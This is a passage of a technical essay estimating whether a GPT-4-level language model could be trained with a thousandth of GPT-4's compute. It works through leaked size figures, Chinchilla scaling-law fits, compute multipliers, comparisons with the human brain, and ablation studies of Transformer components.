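# How far the compute and data needed to train a GPT-4-level model could fall

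## What a thousandfold reduction would mean

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. By the usual outside estimate, its training took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Other developers have since matched it on many tests for considerably less. How much further the cost could fall affects who will be able to build such models. A demanding version of the question is whether someone could reach GPT-4's level with a thousandth of the compute, starting from a minimal codebase and without a laboratory's private code, data or trained models. A minimal codebase here means a short public training script, such as Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT or nanochat.

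A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and after each batch of text an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions on text held out from training, and lower is better. It is calculated as the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A loss of 2 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 14%.

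After pretraining, developers post-train the model on example answers, human ratings or tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions instead of just predicting text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining, and the version without post-training did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average. The question about compute is therefore mostly about pretraining.

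### The compute estimate for GPT-4

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.14. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple rule for estimating the total. For every token the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4 FLOP. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The rule leaves out some compute that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but this is a small share of the total for large models reading short passages.

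GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a design whose layers contain several parallel blocks ("experts"), only a few of which work on any given token. For such a model, the rule includes only the active parameters, the ones that a token uses.

OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training compute, and its report gives competition and safety as the reasons. The figures in circulation come from a leak. In July 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which drew on what they called "many sources", and the paywalled details soon appeared on Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in all, sixteen experts of about 111 billion each with two at work at a time, and about 13 trillion tokens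 of training text. Two experts make 222 billion, and the parts of the network that every token passes through bring the active total to about 280 billion. The 13 trillion includes repeated passes over the same text. Then:

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute estimate can be checked against the reported hardware. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a secondary source for the leaked details, reports that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the cluster could have done 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. At a third of that peak rate, which is plausible for a job this large, the total is 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, also used hardware and duration to estimate 2.1 × 10^25, the figure most people cite. The close match is limited evidence that the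 figure is right, because the parameter, token and chip counts all seem to come from the same leak, and OpenAI has confirmed none of them.

Epoch AI labels its own figure for GPT-4's compute "low-precision". Even the entries its database marks as "Confident" are accurate only to within a factor of 3, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports an Epoch range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4. If that range is right, a run of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP could be anywhere from about 500 to about 5,000 times smaller than GPT-4's. The figures for some other closed models are worse, because Epoch has no details of their training and infers their compute from benchmark scores. In the cases it could check, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They can't be used as evidence of how efficient a model was, because Epoch has to assume that efficiency to make them.

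### The size of the target

A thousandth of the central estimate for GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

After a thousandfold reduction, renting the chips to train a GPT-4-level model would cost about $30,000. Nvidia's H100 chip does at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming 40% utilization, it does 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the training run would take about 15,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI puts the rent of an H100 at $1.50 to $3 an hour, typically $2, which gives a range of $22,000 to $44,000 for the run. Karpathy's bill for one nanochat run, which Willison (2026) quotes as about $73 for three hours on eight H100s, works out to about $3 per GPU-hour, the top of Epoch AI's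 range. One machine with eight H100s would need eleven weeks to train the model, and a thousand H100s would need about fifteen hours.

| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million | $30 million |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 220,000 | $440,000 |
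| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 13 billion | 265 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 15,000 | $30,000 |

A university group could pay for this, and so could some individuals. But OpenAI trained models with roughly this much compute while developing GPT-4, and it predicted some of GPT-4's results by extrapolating from models that had used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. With the methods OpenAI had in 2022, then, 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP was enough to train a test model that fell far short of GPT-4.

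### How to split a budget between model and data

The 13 billion parameters and 265 billion tokens in the last row follow from research on how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss as a function of model size and data:

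L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Compute-optimal training splits a fixed compute budget C between parameters N and tokens D to give the lowest loss. Substituting C/(6N) for D leaves the loss as a function of N alone, and it is lowest where the gain from a few more parameters equals the harm from the correspondingly fewer tokens. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, that exponent is close to one half, so model size and data grow at nearly the same rate and the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating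 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice on Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took the same compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

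Their published coefficients, oddly, did not support the ratio of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Their refit brings the ratio back to about 20:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. Setting that equal to 2.1 × 10^22 gives 13 billion parameters and 265 billion tokens, and the refitted formula gives the same answer for that budget. With a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the model would therefore have about 1/21 of GPT-4's active parameters and train on about 1/49 of the text.

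The formula puts the loss of this smaller model at 2.10, compared with 1.90 for a model with GPT-4's leaked parameter and token counts. With unchanged methods, the two penalties add up to 0.28 for the small run and 0.08 for the large one, and better methods or better data would have to make up the difference. This is only a rough indication of the improvement needed. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models (ones that use every parameter for every token) and to their own text, so 1.90 is not an estimate of GPT-4's real loss.

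Even this calls for some caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments used up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The target is only seven times that, but GPT-4's training compute is about 7,000 times that.

The ratio of 20 also minimises only training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers who expect many users often train a small model on far more text than this ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. This uses more compute than is needed to reach the same training loss, so the training compute of a commercial model tends to overstate the minimum.

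### Compute multipliers

The standard measure of progress in methods is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to reach a given result. If a script reaches some loss with 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the same script with a better optimiser reaches it with 3 × 10^20, the optimiser's multiplier is 2.

Multipliers compound if the methods do not overlap, so ten independent improvements worth a factor of 2 each would give a factor of 1,024. A thousandfold reduction may be further away than this suggests. Two methods can fix the same inefficiency, in which case their combined gain is less than the product of their multipliers. The multiplier for some improvements also changes with the amount of compute, according to a guide to software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter, which calls the same quantity "compute efficiency gain". For these improvements,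 a multiplier of 2 in a $73 run could be much higher or lower in a $30,000 run.

### What "GPT-4-level" can mean

A compute multiplier compares the compute needed to reach the same result, and GPT-4's result can be measured in several ways. Loss is the cleanest measure because it improves smoothly with compute and does not require developers to choose which skills to test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should adopt loss as a common measure, and has published some of OpenAI's internal figures. But two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same held-out text and corrected for differences in how it is split into tokens, and outsiders have never had general access to the pretrained GPT-4.

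Most people therefore use benchmarks. The scores below come from OpenAI's report and from Epoch AI's public database entry for the model, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*.

| Measure | What it tests | GPT-4 of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 92.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 36% |
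| METR time horizon | Length, in human working time, of tasks the model completes half the time | About 5 minutes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 122 |

These scores vary widely in how hard they are to match, and anyone who can choose the test can also choose training text to suit it. The 36% on GPQA Diamond is not much to beat, because guessing on this four-option test earns 25%. MMLU requires a lot of stored knowledge, which a model with few parameters has less room for. GSM-8K requires short chains of arithmetic, which a small model can be trained on. OpenAI also included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data.

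A combined index makes that harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who took different exams. A statistical model uses all the available scores together to estimate a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

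Even so, the score that defines a GPT-4-level model has changed, although GPT-4 itself has not. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* listed the model at 126, four points higher than the current score. That difference is not negligible, since Epoch noted when it launched the index that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon.

Matching GPT-4 probably takes the least compute when the measure is a single benchmark that the developer picks in advance, and the most when it is loss on broad, ordinary text, which requires knowing a little about nearly everything. People who define "GPT-4-level" by different measures can therefore disagree about whether a 13-billion-parameter model qualifies, even if they agree on all of its results.

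### A thousandfold less than what?

The natural baseline is the compute used to train GPT-4, and a thousandth of that is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. But someone thinking in terms of the script may mean a thousandth of the compute that the unimproved script would need to reach GPT-4's level. The gap between these two targets depends on how efficient the script is compared with OpenAI's 2022 recipe.

The difficulty of a thousandfold reduction depends on the script it starts from. If the bare script, which trains a dense model on ordinary web text, would need 10^26 FLOP, the reduction brings that to 10^23, only about 200 times less than GPT-4 used. If the script already contains enough recent public research to need just 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the target falls to 5 × 10^21, more than 4,000 times less than GPT-4 used, which is much harder to reach.

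The choice of starting script matters for the same reason. nanoGPT stays close to the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, whereas Karpathy keeps merging improvements into nanochat, many of them from modded-nanogpt, a public speed-record project, so each month's version leaves a little less room for improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, is sceptical of claims about exponential gains in training efficiency and uses nanochat to check them. Nobody has used either script to train a model to GPT-4's level by any broad measure, so the compute needed has to be extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. GPT-4's own compute is also uncertain, but it is a better baseline because that training run took place.

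### What goes on the bill

The figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP covers one successful training run. It leaves out the smaller runs OpenAI used to tune its methods, so a fair comparison would also leave them out for a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. But these smaller runs could easily use far more compute in total than the final run. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month, or 23,000 of the target size, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A laboratory can search for a more efficient recipe on a scale that a person with $30,000 cannot, and if it publishes the recipe, that person can use it without repeating the search.

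Data preparation raises the same difficulty. Developers now use models to filter web text, and reading takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A filter with a billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the entire budget. A developer who downloads an already filtered dataset uses none of this compute. Distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, can rely on even more compute from outside the budget, because training the teacher may have taken more than training GPT-4.

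Compute can also move out of pretraining. A small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers may match GPT-4's benchmark scores, but it uses more computation for every question. Post-training adds abilities that hardly show up in loss. For this reason, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats training on human ratings separately from efficiency, as a change that no multiplier really captures. Whether a model with heavy post-training counts as a GPT-4-level model trained with less compute again depends on the chosen measure.

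If the question is about compute, savings from cheaper hardware should not count. The price of a training run can change while the number of operations stays the same. In Epoch's simulation, described by The Decoder, a GPT-4-sized run on graphics cards from 2012 cost about ten times as much as the same number of operations on modern chips. GPT-4's training cost about $63 million, according to the leak. At $2 per H100-hour, the same operations now cost about $30 million, roughly half as much, without any improvement in methods. Karpathy's figure of a 600-fold fall over seven years in the cost of training a GPT-2-level model, quoted by Willison, is also in dollars, and part of that fall is due to the chips.

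## What scaling laws and the human brain imply about the minimum

Nobody has proved how little compute a GPT-4-level model needs. For known methods, the Chinchilla formula predicts how much a thousandfold cut in compute would increase the loss. People learn to talk and reason from far less text than GPT-4 did, which suggests that much better methods exist.

### How much loss a thousandfold cut adds

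In the formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the two penalties, A/N^α and B/D^β, add up to the reducible loss. At the best split between model size and data, moving a little compute from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. That happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, so the two penalties keep the same ratio at every budget and shrink at the same rate. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and putting this into A/N^α gives:

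L − E = K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant that depends on A, B and the two exponents. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) derives a reducible loss of 1070 × C^(−0.154) from the rounded coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

Cutting compute by a factor of 1,000 multiplies reducible loss by 1,000^γ, so the size of the increase depends only on the exponent γ. The Chinchilla paper's original unrounded coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in its source file, give a γ of 0.155. Their own refit gives 0.178. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to Chinchilla results on C4, a public collection of web text, and got a γ close to the refit's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fitted the best achievable loss directly against compute in new experiments and found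 an exponent of only about 0.1.

| Fit | α | β | γ | Reducible loss after a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 2.9 times larger |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 3.4 times larger |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 3.4 times larger |
| *Resolving Discrepancies* | – | – | about 0.10 | 2.0 times larger |

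At 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a new method has to cut the reducible loss from 0.38 to 0.13 (66%) under the original Chinchilla fit, or from 0.28 to 0.08 (71%) under the refit.

Because the exponent is so small, a modest reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. A method that lowers reducible loss by 10% has a compute multiplier of 1.8 to 2.0, and one that halves it has a multiplier of 49 to 88. A smaller exponent makes it easier in this sense for a small run to match a large one, because the difference in loss between them is smaller.

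The exponents are uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of published training results, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other coefficients that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, but on synthetic data they found a 75-fold difference even between fits within 1% of the optimum. The factor of 2.9 to 3.4 therefore fairly summarizes the published fits, but it is a much weaker guide to what happens at 10^25 FLOP, far beyond the Chinchilla experiments.

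### Lower constants or steeper slopes

If a better method lowers A and B by the same proportion, reducible loss falls by that proportion at every compute budget, and the compute multiplier is the same for small and large runs. If it raises α and β, its advantage grows with compute.

The table below compares the two, starting from the refit's γ of 0.178. For the methods with higher exponents, it assumes that the old and new methods have the same loss at 10^19 FLOP, which is somewhat less compute than a $73 nanochat run uses. The last row instead assumes that the new method has half the old one's reducible loss at that point.

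| What the new method changes | Multiplier against an old run of 10^22 FLOP | Multiplier against an old run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A and B 10% lower | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A and B halved | 49 | 49 |
| A and B 71% lower | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exponents 25% higher | 4 | 16 |
| Exponents 50% higher | 10 | 100 |
| Exponents doubled | 32 | 1,000 |
| A head start of half the loss, and exponents 50% higher | 130 | 1,300 |

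At 10^22 FLOP, lowering the constants is the more promising way to get a large multiplier. By 10^25 FLOP, the gains from a steeper slope have accumulated over six orders of magnitude, and a combination of moderate changes gives a multiplier above 1,000. Doubling the exponents is still a demanding assumption, because it would raise γ from 0.18 to 0.36, a far bigger change than any difference between the fits above.

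Much depends on the scale at which the old and new methods reach the same loss with the same compute. If A and B stayed unchanged, raising α and β by 14% would match GPT-4's loss with a thousandth of its compute. But the two methods would then tie at a model with one parameter trained on one token, and a new run of 10^19 FLOP would match an old run more than 300 times larger. Anyone with a rented machine would notice such a gain within an afternoon. A slope change that helps only above 10^19 FLOP is harder to find, because cheap experiments would not reveal it. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether real methods steepen the slope.

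A better split between parameters and data will not provide the missing factor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a popular way of choosing the split overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60% when applied to Meta's Llama 3 results, but this mistake wastes only 6.5% of the compute.

### What could set a floor

**The entropy of text.** The constant E in the Chinchilla scaling law is meant to capture the unpredictability of text itself. The original fit estimates it at 1.69 and a later refit at 1.82. These estimates differ by more than the whole reducible loss that the refit assigns to a run of GPT-4's size. E may also include errors that a different kind of model would avoid. Even a precise value would only be a lower limit on loss. GPT-4's loss is somewhere above that limit, and the entropy of text can't be used to estimate how little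 compute or data a model would need to match it.

A model can recall an arbitrary fact, such as the year a bridge opened, only if its parameters store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8.

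*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter, below the range of 2 to 4, for very small models that memorised random labels. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), such figures hold for particular dataset sizes and are not a general law of how capacity grows.

By these measurements, a model with 13 billion parameters can store a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion parameters could hold. They suggest that a well-trained model with 10 billion parameters might match GPT-4's knowledge.

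Results from real models are less encouraging. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested about 200 models on 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity and compared the scores of 93 of them with their known sizes. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which on this trend corresponds to roughly 600 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 3. The same trend predicts a score of about 42% for a model with 13 billion parameters.

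Factual recall also hardly improved among models of a fixed size between 2023 and 2026, while their GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month. Li's result may understate progress on facts, because newer models decline to answer more often and the test treats a refusal as not knowing the answer. It's still the best evidence that better methods reduce the model size needed for reasoning much faster than the size needed for recalling facts.

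This limit applies directly to parameters and only indirectly to compute. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicts factual recall better than the number of active parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained such models with 32 experts and lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although each token used less than 9% of the parameters. A developer can therefore add storage without adding much computation.

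Filling the storage is harder than providing it. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has 54 words, or perhaps 70 tokens, and carries about 48 bits. Training on 265 billion tokens of only such biographies, each seen 100 times, would teach a model 1.8 billion bits, about a seventh of what 13 billion parameters could hold at 1 bit each. Ordinary web text would probably teach it less. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, though labelling the useful text with its source reduced the loss to a factor of 2. But the 100 exposures reflect present training methods, and nobody has shown that a learner needs that many.

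Learning theory has proofs that some tasks take enormous computation to learn, at least with certain methods. In a standard example, each string of 100 bits has a label that depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd or even. There are 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of positions, and any learner that relies on imprecise averages over many examples, as gradient-based training largely does, provably needs computation that grows with this number. The proof doesn't cover other methods, and schoolbook algebra solves the same puzzle from little more than 100 examples in about a million operations. No one has shown that predicting ordinary text or passing GPT-4's exams requires a model to solve a task of this kind.

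None of these lower bounds is tight. Tightening any of them would require a figure that nobody has, such as how many bits of knowledge GPT-4-level performance takes or how few times a model must see each bit to learn it.

### The human brain as a comparison

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is the usual source for the brain's computing power. Working mainly from the number of synapses and how often they are active, Carlsmith arrived at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second and thought 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. This is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same tasks with the right software, which may be very hard to write. Eighteen years last 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, which gives these totals:

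| Brain, FLOP per second | Total over 18 years | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 3,700 times less |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 37 times less |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 times more |

A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is toward the bottom of this range. A childhood of learning would use that amount only if the brain does about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second. On the central estimate, it uses about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute.

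The difference in text is far larger. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day for 18 years and, for the last ten, also reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute. That is about 190 million words, or 260 million tokens at Liu's rate of 1.4 tokens per word. GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens are 50,000 times the child's total, and even the 265 billion tokens of the thousandfold-smaller run are 1,000 times the child's total. Experiments with child-sized datasets are attempts to close this gap.

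Together, the two comparisons imply that the brain uses over 1,000 times more computation per token than GPT-4's training did. Human learning is therefore strong evidence that a system can learn from much less data, but much weaker evidence about compute, because the brain may learn more from each sentence by doing more computation on it.

One objection to the comparison with the brain is that evolution had already trained it over hundreds of millions of years, and that this compute should be counted too. The usual reply is that evolution can have passed on little of that training as knowledge. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that the genome holds at most about a billion bits. The parameters of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 200 times that at 16 bits each. Evolution could still pass on a learning algorithm with some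 useful biases, which makes it more like the research behind a training recipe, and GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP leaves out that research too. This justifies excluding evolution's compute from the comparison, but it also means that a very efficient recipe may exist and still take an immense search to find.

Children also see, touch and act, while GPT-4 learned mostly from text. The eye alone sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, so by raw volume a child takes in more data than GPT-4 did. But most of that data is redundant, and people blind from birth learn language and reason normally, so vision can't explain a 50,000-fold gap in text. Children can ask questions and try things out, which a model can't do during pretraining, and this may explain more of the gap.

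The hardest objection to answer is that people know much less than GPT-4. On MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, crowdworkers without special training scored about 35%, while GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. People do even worse on loss. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even quite small models predict the next token better than people do. So a child who grows up on 260 million tokens doesn't reach GPT-4's level in loss or broad knowledge. But the brain does show that good reasoning needs little text, which fits Li's finding that the improvement in models of a fixed size has been in reasoning.

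### Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to put a number on how much room for improvement is left. Its estimate is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of between a million and 10^16. The starting point is a future system that can fully automate AI research, which Forethought assumes takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 by its reckoning, so the system would be 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought widens this to between 2 and 6. It then lists ways in which human learning itself falls short of the best possible:

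| Possible improvement on human learning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |

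Multiplied together, these factors come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because it suspects some double counting. It then adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step. It says the ranges involve "a fair amount of guesswork".

The largest reduction in the high-end estimate comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the brain, and it deserves little weight. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but, at one data point per second for 30 years, sees only about 10^9 data points. If synapses are counted as parameters, the formula implies that the brain is far too large for its data, and that a smaller model with more data could reach the same loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. But it also implies that the brain performs only as well as a model trained with about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $30. People can do a great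 deal that no such model can, so the brain evidently does not follow the formula.

Forethought also treats its range as room for greater ability at a fixed amount of compute, not for less compute at a fixed ability. A system can keep improving on the same hardware for a long time, but the compute needed for a given level of ability reaches a minimum sooner, because the model still has to take in and store whatever that level requires.

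The starting point also matters. GPT-4's training used about 20 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, not 10,000 times, and GPT-4 was well short of the expert researcher that Forethought has in mind. Two of the listed gains would also hardly help a single general model, because spending more time on relevant material suits a specialist and coordination between copies happens after training. Without those two and the doubtful gain from more data, the remaining factors multiply to between about 80 and 9 million. That range includes a thousandfold gain but doesn't show that one is likely.

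## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

Researchers can test whether a method lowers the constants or steepens the slope by training models with and without it on the same text and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for many of the main changes to language models since 2012. They wanted to find which changes accounted for an earlier estimate, from a statistical study of published models, that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 10× in total, and others, for which they relied on the literature, by less than another factor of 10. This leaves a factor of more than 220, which they explain by two changes that improve efficiency far more in large training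 runs than in small ones.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their tests on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and it is the design behind GPT-4 and nearly all its rivals. Its attention layers let the model use every earlier token in the passage when processing the current one. The researchers swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's adjustments) and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because every variant could reach it, but a model at that level is very poor, typically giving the correct token a probability of 0.5%.

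| Newer method | Alternative | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

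Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers to keep them from growing too large or shrinking towards zero, and RMSNorm is a simpler version of it. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. The activation function is the non-linear step inside each layer, and the schedule sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training.

They used published estimates of at most 2× for the gain from mixture-of-experts, 1.68× for better tokenisers and at most 3× for better data. They left the tokeniser and data gains out of their total because they considered them too uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is especially doubtful about the tokeniser figure, which seems to come from comparing a good tokeniser with one that was trained only on English and then used on several languages.

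Multiplying the gains from individual components overstates their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule), multiplying the individual results gave an expected efficiency loss of 3.55×, but the loss estimated from fitted curves was only 1.33×. This is probably because an old component works worse in a new model than alongside the components it was originally used with. The size of the overstatement is less certain, because individual training curves gave a loss of 2.7× for the same comparison.

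### Gains that grow with compute

Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and has to carry everything it needs from earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted these curves:

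LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer has the larger constant but also the larger exponent, so its advantage grows with compute. In the first version of the study, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at the same two levels of loss, and an extrapolated 77 at the compute of 2017's notable models. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.39, so each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up, which raises the compute multiplier by a factor of 2.4.

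This improvement is scale-dependent. The multiplier quadruples between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP without any new invention. If budgets rise each year, comparing each year's models with an old LSTM will therefore show steady progress in methods, even if nobody invents anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of this effect using the first version's figures. The extrapolated gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400×, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

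Most of the other changes did not behave like this. The choice between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent made little difference to the slope. Reverting the four components also made little difference, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern parts and 0.089 for the old ones. If that gap is real, the 1.33× gain would roughly double by 2 × 10^22 FLOP but would still be small.

**The Chinchilla correction.** The second scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. At small budgets the two rules give similar results, but the old rule's error grows with compute. Using the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive for it, the old rule would give these runs:

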